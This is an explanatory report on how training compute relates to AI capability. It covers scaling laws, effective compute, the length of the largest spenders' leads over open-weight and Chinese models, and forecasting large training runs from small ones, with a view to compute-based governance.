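# Access to large compute, early knowledge of AI capabilities, and compute monitoring as a basis for governance

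## Compute, training and capability

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that the compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and few organisations can afford the largest amounts. This raises the questions of whether the organisations with the most compute learn what AI can do before everyone else, and whether outsiders, especially governments, can find out by monitoring where compute is and what it is used for.

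*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, starts from the premise that the public cannot see inside AI companies. As a remedy, it offers three measurements, including how a company divides up its compute. How much outsiders could learn from this depends on how closely compute tracks what models can do.

### Operations, chips and clusters

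Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed and is easily confused with the total. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. One A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

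A large training run needs a cluster, which is a group of thousands of chips wired together to work on one model. A data centre may house one or several clusters. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts usually convert them into equivalents of one well-known chip, Nvidia's H100. *AI scaling*, an index of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026. These had the computing power of 2 million H100s. The number of chips had risen by about 65% in a quarter while their total computing power had doubled, so a count of chips alone would have missed about a third of the growth.

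### What each stage spends compute on

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes an enormous amount of text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each point it predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely.

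The cost of this stage follows a simple rule. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token,

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a plain origin. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, or 2 FLOP. Working out how each parameter ought to change takes about twice as much, another 4.

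Pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, this would occupy about 32,000 A100s for a week, or 3,200 for ten weeks, but real runs take longer because they fall well short of full speed. Many recent models are not dense, meaning that they send each token through only a fraction of their parameters. For these models, N should count only the parameters used for each token.

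Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, often many times each. A checker scores the attempts, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring ones more likely. Much of the compute therefore goes into generating attempts, which the 6ND rule does not capture. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and the later training lets the model access that knowledge.

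Heim and Koessler estimated that in 2024 post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and they advised regulators to leave it out when counting training compute. Their estimate predates the spread of reasoning models, which developers train with RL to work through a problem at length before answering, so it is not a reliable guide to 2026.

Inference means running a finished model. It needs only the prediction step, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The model in the example would use 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it wrote, and after 30 trillion tokens, inference would have used as much compute as pretraining. A popular model can exceed that amount. A user with a big budget can also use more compute on a single question by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best.

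### Loss, perplexity and the scaling law

The standard measure of whether pretraining is working is the loss, which captures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka illustrates it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave "chocolate", and does the same for the other words. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities.

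Suppose the model assigned a probability of 5% to "really" after "I", then 50% to "like" and 4% to "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.69 and 3.22, and their average, the loss, is 2.30. Perplexity is the number e raised to the power of the loss, here 10. This is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely words each time. If a better model assigned 32% to "chocolate" and the same probabilities to the other words, the loss would fall to 1.61 and the perplexity to 5.

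In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, describes pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The equivalence comes from information theory, in which a word can be stored in fewer bits when a model gives it a higher probability. For example, "chocolate" takes about 4.6 bits to store with one model and 1.6 with another that predicts it better.

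Models split text into tokens in different ways, and testers use different text. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, this makes loss figures hard to compare between model families. They are much more informative within one family, on one fixed set of text.

Loss falls in a regular way as training runs grow, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. The best-known version, which Hoffmann and colleagues at the laboratory DeepMind published in 2022, has the form

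L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the training run, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, E and the two exponents by training many models and fitting the equation to the results.

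The exponents are roughly 0.3, so ten times the parameters cut the second term in half. A developer who has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and data gets about 3.2 times as much of each, which shrinks both penalties by about 30%. Shrinking them by another 30% takes another tenfold increase in compute. These figures hold for one method and one kind of data, and a better method changes the constants. Developers also use such fits to forecast the results of large runs from small ones.

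### Performance and capability

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish a model's performance, measured by a metric such as loss on a test set, from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. The distinction matters because a lower loss is not useful in itself. They argue that performance rises continuously, while capabilities may emerge abruptly and are harder to predict.

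Some of this abruptness is arithmetic. If a programming task has fifty steps and all of them must go right, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. The reliability of each step has risen gradually, but someone who looks only at finished programs sees the model go from useless to dependable. Loss can also hide a change because it is an average over every token in the test text. Only a handful of those tokens may depend on a particular skill, so a model can gain the skill while the average barely changes.

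For some tasks, the jumps are an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring and would vanish if testers gave marks for partial success. But someone who wants a working program, or fears a working cyberattack, cares whether the whole task succeeds. A smooth curve for each step helps with prediction only if someone knows in advance which steps matter and how reliable they have to be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

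Tests called benchmarks measure capability directly, but a benchmark can no longer separate good models once they all score near 100%. A capability index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score. The most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to place each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best explain all the results together. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that not every model has to take every test, so harder benchmarks can extend the scale when older ones no longer separate good models.

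The ECI's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, with an uncertainty range from 115 to 133, so small gaps between older models mean little. By September 2026 the top score was 166, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which adds internal benchmarks. The two versions give similar scores. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, for example, scores about 147 on the ECI and 149 on the AECI.

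For a while, loss predicted capability scores very well. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) compared 30 public models and found that their average benchmark scores rose almost linearly with their ability to compress text. Models with heavy RL training do not fit this pattern. The figures in the table come from Kaplan's article, as reported by the Chinese news outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

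| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, but they differ by up to 22 points in capability, more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is clearly less capable. The GPT and Claude losses can't be compared with each other, because OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase and Anthropic used a different measure.

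*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives one estimate of how much recent progress loss misses. It found that among open-weight reasoning models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with equally good pretraining, ECI scores still rose about half as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). Ivanov, who wrote the paper, is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

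Pretraining loss can also start falling much faster without an equal speed-up in measured capability. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a study of OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR saw no speed-up of that size in the ECI. A given drop in loss therefore does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability, and an observer who knows only the loss can overestimate or underestimate that gain.

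### Effective compute

Methods improve too. Epoch AI uses the term algorithmic progress for changes in algorithms, data and training techniques that let a model reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the standard examples of the field's move from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, and the arrival of reasoning models.

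Effective compute is the physical compute of a run multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. At that pace, efficiency improves sixteenfold in three years, so a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of the period has an effective compute of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Engineers can count physical compute, but effective compute is always an estimate. It is less reliable than the formula suggests because some improvements help large runs far more than small ones, so no single multiplier is right for both.

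Several laws impose special duties on developers whose models take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders tend to guess too high. 机器之心 reports this alongside Kaplan's explanation that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in capability. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and RL all use it. The link between capability and the FLOP count of a single training run has weakened, but a company's total compute may still be a good indicator of how fast it can improve its methods.

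### Having compute and having weights

Having large amounts of compute and having an advanced model are different things, though people often talk as if one implied the other. A trained model is a file of weights. The example model above would take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training it took thousands of chips working for months, but a single well-equipped server can run it. Anyone who obtains the weights, by download or by theft, can have the model without paying to train it.

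A cloud company may own vast numbers of chips, rent them out, and have no leading model of its own. A developer with a finished but unreleased model knows things about AI that a rival with twice as many chips does not. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so ranking organizations by chip use would be a poor guide to which ones have the most capable models.

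## Why the largest spenders reach new capabilities first, and for how long

An organisation that spends more on compute than its rivals can usually reach a new capability first. The capability then gets cheaper, and the rivals reach it too. Pilz and colleagues explain both with one simple model. Adding numbers to the model gives a rough estimate of how long the head start lasts, which can be checked against measurements from 2025 and 2026.

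### From money to performance

Training turns money into performance in two steps. An organisation spends i dollars, which buy b operations, and those operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

The function f_h is the price performance of hardware, or how many operations a dollar buys. The function f_a is algorithmic efficiency, or how much performance the operations yield. Together they give

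p = f_a(f_h(i))

Machine learning chips have roughly doubled the operations they deliver per dollar every two years, and better methods have reduced the operations needed for a given result even faster. The same investment will therefore buy higher performance next year.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more organisations can afford it. For example, the cost of training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image test, with 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so an organisation that could already afford the best model can now train a better one. Because the same fall in costs produces both effects, it doesn't by itself let small spenders catch up with large ones.

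Their example has three actors. A large investor spends heavily to advance the state of the art. A secondary actor, such as a company that adds AI to its products, has a moderate budget. The third is an individual or small academic group with very little compute. All three want Capability X, which appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first, none of them can reach that level. After one round of efficiency improvements, only the large investor can. The secondary actor reaches it after a second round, and the individual or small group after a third. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the others cannot yet reach.

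To keep the example simple, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and hardware, and that actors can only use models they trained themselves. None of these assumptions is true, and the head start depends heavily on how far reality departs from each one.

### The length of the lead

Under those assumptions, the lead is easy to calculate. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. If the follower's compute is b, its effective compute after t years is b × g^t, and the leader's is R × b × g^t. The leader reaches Capability X at a time t1 and the follower at a later time t2. Both have the same effective compute at the moment they get there, so

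R × b × g^t1 = b × g^t2

Dividing both sides by b × g^t1 leaves R = g^(t2 − t1), and taking logarithms gives

lead in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

With ten times the compute and a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the lead is 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years.

The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so extending it is very expensive. A hundred times the compute gives a lead of 2.6 years, only twice the lead from ten times the compute. Doubling the ratio adds less than five months.

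The sixfold gain includes only better methods. If R is a ratio of spending, g should also include cheaper chips. A doubling of computing power per dollar every two years is a factor of 1.4 a year, which raises g from 6 to about 8.5 and shortens the lead from 15 months to 13.

### How fast efficiency improves

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F as

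C = k × ln(F) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b (now a different quantity from the b above) is the quality of the methods and data. If newer models are both larger and better designed, it is hard to tell which change deserves the credit. To get around this, Ho and colleagues estimated k from families of models that Meta had trained in several sizes with a single recipe. On average k was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Reaching the same score therefore took e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times less compute each year.

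The uncertainty is very large, mostly because of k. Meta's Llama 2 family gives a yearly gain of 4, while its Llama 3.1 family gives 20. Taken together, the families give a range of 1 to 50. A tenfold advantage in compute gives a seven-month lead at a yearly gain of 50, but at 1, efficiency doesn't improve and a follower with a fixed budget never catches up. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. They also made a separate estimate from the models that got the most capability out of their compute, whether or not those models were the most capable overall. Its central figure was 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

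Other methods give different estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the price of running models, and finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After restricting the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removing the fall in hardware prices, the paper estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of about 3 a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

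The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper tracks the models that set a new record for the least training compute at each level of capability. The compute needed falls by a median of about 16× a year across levels, or about 60× in an average with subjective weights.

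The table converts these estimates into months of lead.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Lead with 3× the compute | With 10× | With 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 9 | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 3 | 7 | 13 |

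A tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of between seven months and two years. Epoch AI warns that existing estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change a result by nearly a factor of ten.

There is a case for using the higher estimates to predict how fast followers catch up, because a follower needs to match an existing capability, and the records that MIRI tracks measure that directly. But a different developer may hold the record at each level of capability, so any one rival is likely to progress more slowly than the trend. Some of the record-holding models may also have learned from the output of larger ones, so the estimates may already include some copying. Followers with very little compute may progress more slowly than any estimate in the table, since many improvements work best at large scale. In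 *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale from 2012 to 2023, compared with a common estimate of 22,000-fold overall.

### Rising budgets

Leading AI companies have increased their spending on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

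If the leader's compute grows by a factor of s each year while the follower's stays flat, the lead lengthens by ln(s)/ln(g) years each year. With s = 4 and g = 6, that is 0.77 years, or about nine months.

If the follower's compute grows just as fast, the lead shortens instead. The ratio R stays the same, but the follower reaches the leader's old position sooner because it has both better methods and more compute. The lead becomes ln(R)/ln(g × s). For a tenfold ratio this is 2.30 / 3.18 years, or just under nine months, compared with 15 months when neither budget grows.

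The second case looks closer to recent history. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Ho, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Ho nevertheless guesses that the overall gap between American and Chinese developers hasn't changed much over time. The gap in the size of training runs has grown, though not dramatically. Ho thinks the overall gap could widen over the next few years because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit China's supply of chips.

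### Unequal access to better methods

Leading developers have become much more secretive. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues also note that companies such as Google design their own chips, and that internal teams probably get these chips earlier and more cheaply than customers do. If a leader's private methods make its compute m times as productive, its lead becomes ln(R × m)/ln(g). If m is 2, the 15-month lead would grow to 20 months.

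A poorer rival might have better methods. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for differences in developers' methods across 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release period and developer. Shared improvements in methods raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or three- to fourfold a year. Some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

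These differences mattered most for smaller models. At the frontier, among the most capable models of the time, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Even among a single developer's models, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for size and date.

Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives reasons to doubt that poorer developers can invent better methods than richer ones. Testing a new method takes compute, and AI companies use more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Richer developers can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But scarcity gives poorer developers a reason to try risky ideas for saving compute, while a leader loses far more when a full-scale experiment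 fails.

Copying is easier than inventing. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, some using several times less compute. But a developer that learns a method on the day a rival's model comes out still needs to train its own, which might take three months. Leaders also benefit from copying, especially from open models.

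### Ceilings

Pilz and colleagues expect the leader's advantage to shrink when performance approaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a larger budget now barely improves their accuracy. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) goes further and argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that models with small, fixed budgets will approach the best models in capability, even if the leaders' budgets keep growing exponentially.

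Whether that happens depends on what people care about. Suppose the leader's model makes an error on 0.1% of steps and the follower's on 1%. On a ten-step task, they succeed about 99% and 90% of the time. If both cut their error rates tenfold, they succeed about 99.9% and 99% of the time, so the gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to one. But the longest task each model can finish half the time grows from about 690 steps to 6,900 for the leader and from about 69 to 690 for the follower, so the gap in task length grows tenfold. By both measures, the follower is then exactly where the leader was before the improvement.

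*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this by comparing a leader and a follower whose effective compute grows exponentially, but more slowly for the follower. If the measure of performance has an upper limit, as a test score does, the performance gap always shrinks to zero eventually. If it has no limit, the gap generally closes only when performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that. Even on a measure with a limit, the gap normally widens before it narrows, and the narrowing may take a long time.

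A ceiling therefore makes a lead less valuable without necessarily making it shorter. The formula for the lead doesn't include performance and assumes only that more effective compute gets a developer to the threshold sooner. For a task that becomes dangerous once a model can do it reliably, such as reproducing a software vulnerability, the months before other developers cross the threshold matter more than the difference in scores afterwards.

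### Data, distillation and released weights

Money also can't buy performance if there is no data left to train on. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that developers might exhaust high-quality text by 2026. Training runs have kept growing anyway, and developers now also use other sources, including model-written text. The larger question is who has good data, because Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured gain in efficiency may come from better data rather than better algorithms, and a company can keep its data private. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with many users may be able to apply reinforcement learning directly to those users' feedback, which an outsider without a large user base couldn't do even with plenty of chips.

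Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, helps followers catch up. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considers it the most promising way for poorer developers to keep up, and tentatively estimates that it cuts the compute they need severalfold, though probably not tenfold. It needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of distilling Claude. Fast Company Middle East reports that someone allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts for the same purpose. At 10,000 tokens an answer, that would yield a billion tokens.

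A model's size limits how much it can gain from distillation. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than on other tasks. A follower can only distil a model it can use, so a leader also protects its lead by keeping its best model to itself or offering it only to chosen customers.

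When developers release a model's weights, other people can use the model without training their own, which matters most for the individual in the three-actor example. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of a year or less before, whereas the formula puts someone with a millionth of the leader's compute almost eight years behind. The individual's wait therefore depends on what well-funded developers decide to release, and those decisions change. Meta argued for open release in 2024 and then moved towards closed models, while the Chinese company Baidu abandoned closed models after DeepSeek's success.

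Theft has the same effect on a single model. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal a model. A thief gets the current model but not the compute to train the next one.

### Measured lags

The most recent comparison of open and closed models is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each important open model, it counts the days between when a public closed model first matched or beat its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on December 1. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

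By December 3, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind. This kind of lag is measured back from the current date, so it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The release-day figure is better to compare with the formula because it measures how long a follower took to reach a level the leader had already reached. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the question of when the follower will match today's best model, which requires a forecast.

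Epoch AI reports similar averages. It put open models three months behind on its capability index in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, behind in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, the lag would shrink by about five months a year.

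The measured lag of open models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on those with public questions but 8–10 months on those with private ones. Developers can tune their models to public questions, deliberately or not, so the larger figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open model was 6–7 months behind on cyber capabilities.

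Epoch AI found that Chinese developers have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Every model that led its index in that period was American. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on important benchmarks. That is consistent with Amodei's estimate, since a model may match its rivals on general tests and remain behind in cyber capabilities.

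The comparison between open and closed models overlaps with the one between China and the United States, because many of the best open models are Chinese. Both comparisons cover only publicly available models. A leader's unreleased models may have reached the same scores earlier, which would make its real lead longer than they show.

Most of these lags are between two and ten months, well short of the 15 months that the formula gives for a tenfold advantage with constant budgets. Growing budgets explain part of the difference, since the lead falls to about nine months when both sides' budgets grow fourfold a year. If distillation also reduces the effective advantage from tenfold to about threefold, the lead falls to about four months. That is close to Epoch AI's average for open models, but it doesn't strongly confirm the estimate, because every input is uncertain and other reasonable choices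 would give two months or eight. The lag has not lengthened by most of a year every year, as it would have if the leader's budget had grown fast while the follower's stayed flat, so the measurements do count against that scenario.

SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which the gap opens when closed developers find a new approach and closes as others copy it. For example, DeepSeek's V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out, but OpenAI had already introduced its first reasoning model by then. An average lag of four months may therefore combine a long wait for a new kind of capability with a short wait for a better version of an old kind.

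### Whether compute rank predicts capability rank

Compute predicts capability well over a wide range of sizes. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the compute of the best-performing models grew about 5,000-fold, far more than efficiency did. Their result is weakened by the fact that outsiders had to estimate the compute of the closed models. For GPT-4.5 they use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which is four times the highest figure for any model in Epoch AI's database as of December 2026, according to Our World in Data. Even with a quarter of that figure, their equation would attribute nearly all of the improvement at the frontier to scale. They excluded ten reasoning models. When these were included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

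Among models of similar capability, the ranking breaks down. Epoch AI lists both compute and capability for some of them.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
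| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4, from xAI, used almost eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 half a year later with about a ninetieth of the compute. This is probably because Grok 4 used its compute poorly, the estimate of its compute is too high, or Kimi gained from distillation. For normal efficiency gains to explain the difference, efficiency would have to improve by a factor of thousands each year, far more than any estimate. The scores of the four newer models are within each other's margins of error, so their exact order means little.

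The newest models are harder to compare. GPT-6 Astra has the highest compute estimate, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and in September 2026 it also had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, as a ranking by compute would predict. But Epoch AI found that it did not lead on software engineering, and by December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead on the index that Raschka used. The seven largest known training runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence fits McCandlish's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of its models may also be missing because nobody has estimated their compute. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, and that many of these are the newest leading models.

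The broad pattern is that a few very large spenders are ahead and developers with about a tenth of their compute are some months behind. A company's total compute, which also includes experiments, synthetic data and inference, fits this pattern better than the size of one training run does. Ho could not test this properly because Epoch AI lacks enough data on companies' total compute budgets.

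## Forecasting a large model from smaller training runs

A developer can roughly predict how a large training run will go by training a series of much smaller models, finding a pattern in their results, and extending the pattern to the size it is considering. When this works, the developer learns something about its next model months before the model exists. Small models are cheap to train, so it isn't obvious that this early knowledge requires a lot of compute.

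### The scaling ladder

Researchers call the series of small models a scaling ladder. The developer settles on a recipe, meaning an architecture, a mixture of data and a way of choosing the training settings, and uses it to train models of several sizes. It measures each model's loss on the same text and fits a curve of the form

loss = floor + A × C^(−α)

This is the scaling law described earlier, with model size and data combined into a single variable, the training compute C. Combining them works if the developer always splits its compute between model size and data in the best proportion. The floor is E in the earlier version, and the other term is the reducible loss, the part that more compute can remove.

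The developer then extends the curve to the planned run and decides whether the forecast result is worth the price. Suppose the reducible loss is 1.00 at 10^21 FLOP and α is 0.05. A run of 10^26 FLOP has 100,000 times as much compute, so its reducible loss should be 100,000^(−0.05), or 0.56. If α is really 0.045, the reducible loss will be 0.60, and the developer would need 3.6 times as much compute to reach 0.56.

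Real exponents vary with the data and how the text is split into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues measured 0.093, compared with 0.154 in DeepMind's 2022 study. The floor is also uncertain, because no run reaches it and researchers have to infer it from how the curve bends.

A ladder also depends on how well the developer trains the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. The main difficulty was choosing hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not find a reliable curve. With 64, the curve was visible but forecast poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. The choice mattered less for larger models. The share of combinations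 that came close to the best possible result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

A mistake in extrapolating from small training runs can mislead a whole industry. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded from small models that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. DeepMind's study found that the two should grow at the same rate, and later work traced the disagreement to details such as how the OpenAI researchers counted parameters and tuned their settings. Lourie and colleagues note that developers had meanwhile trained large models on too little text. The two rules give almost the same results at the sizes OpenAI had tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023 the corrected rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

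### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of a leading model appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then forecast GPT-4's final loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was very accurate, though OpenAI made it shortly after the run started and without looking at partial results. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute is right, the largest of the smaller models used at most 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP, which eleven A100s running at full speed could perform in a week.

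OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It didn't extrapolate the pass rate directly. Instead, it took the negative logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged these, and assumed that the average falls as a power of compute:

average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its forecasts before training ended. Most forecasts were close, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. Excluding the hardest problems is a more serious limitation, because those are the problems most likely to distinguish a new model from its predecessors. Small models solve them so rarely that OpenAI couldn't estimate the small models' pass rates on them.

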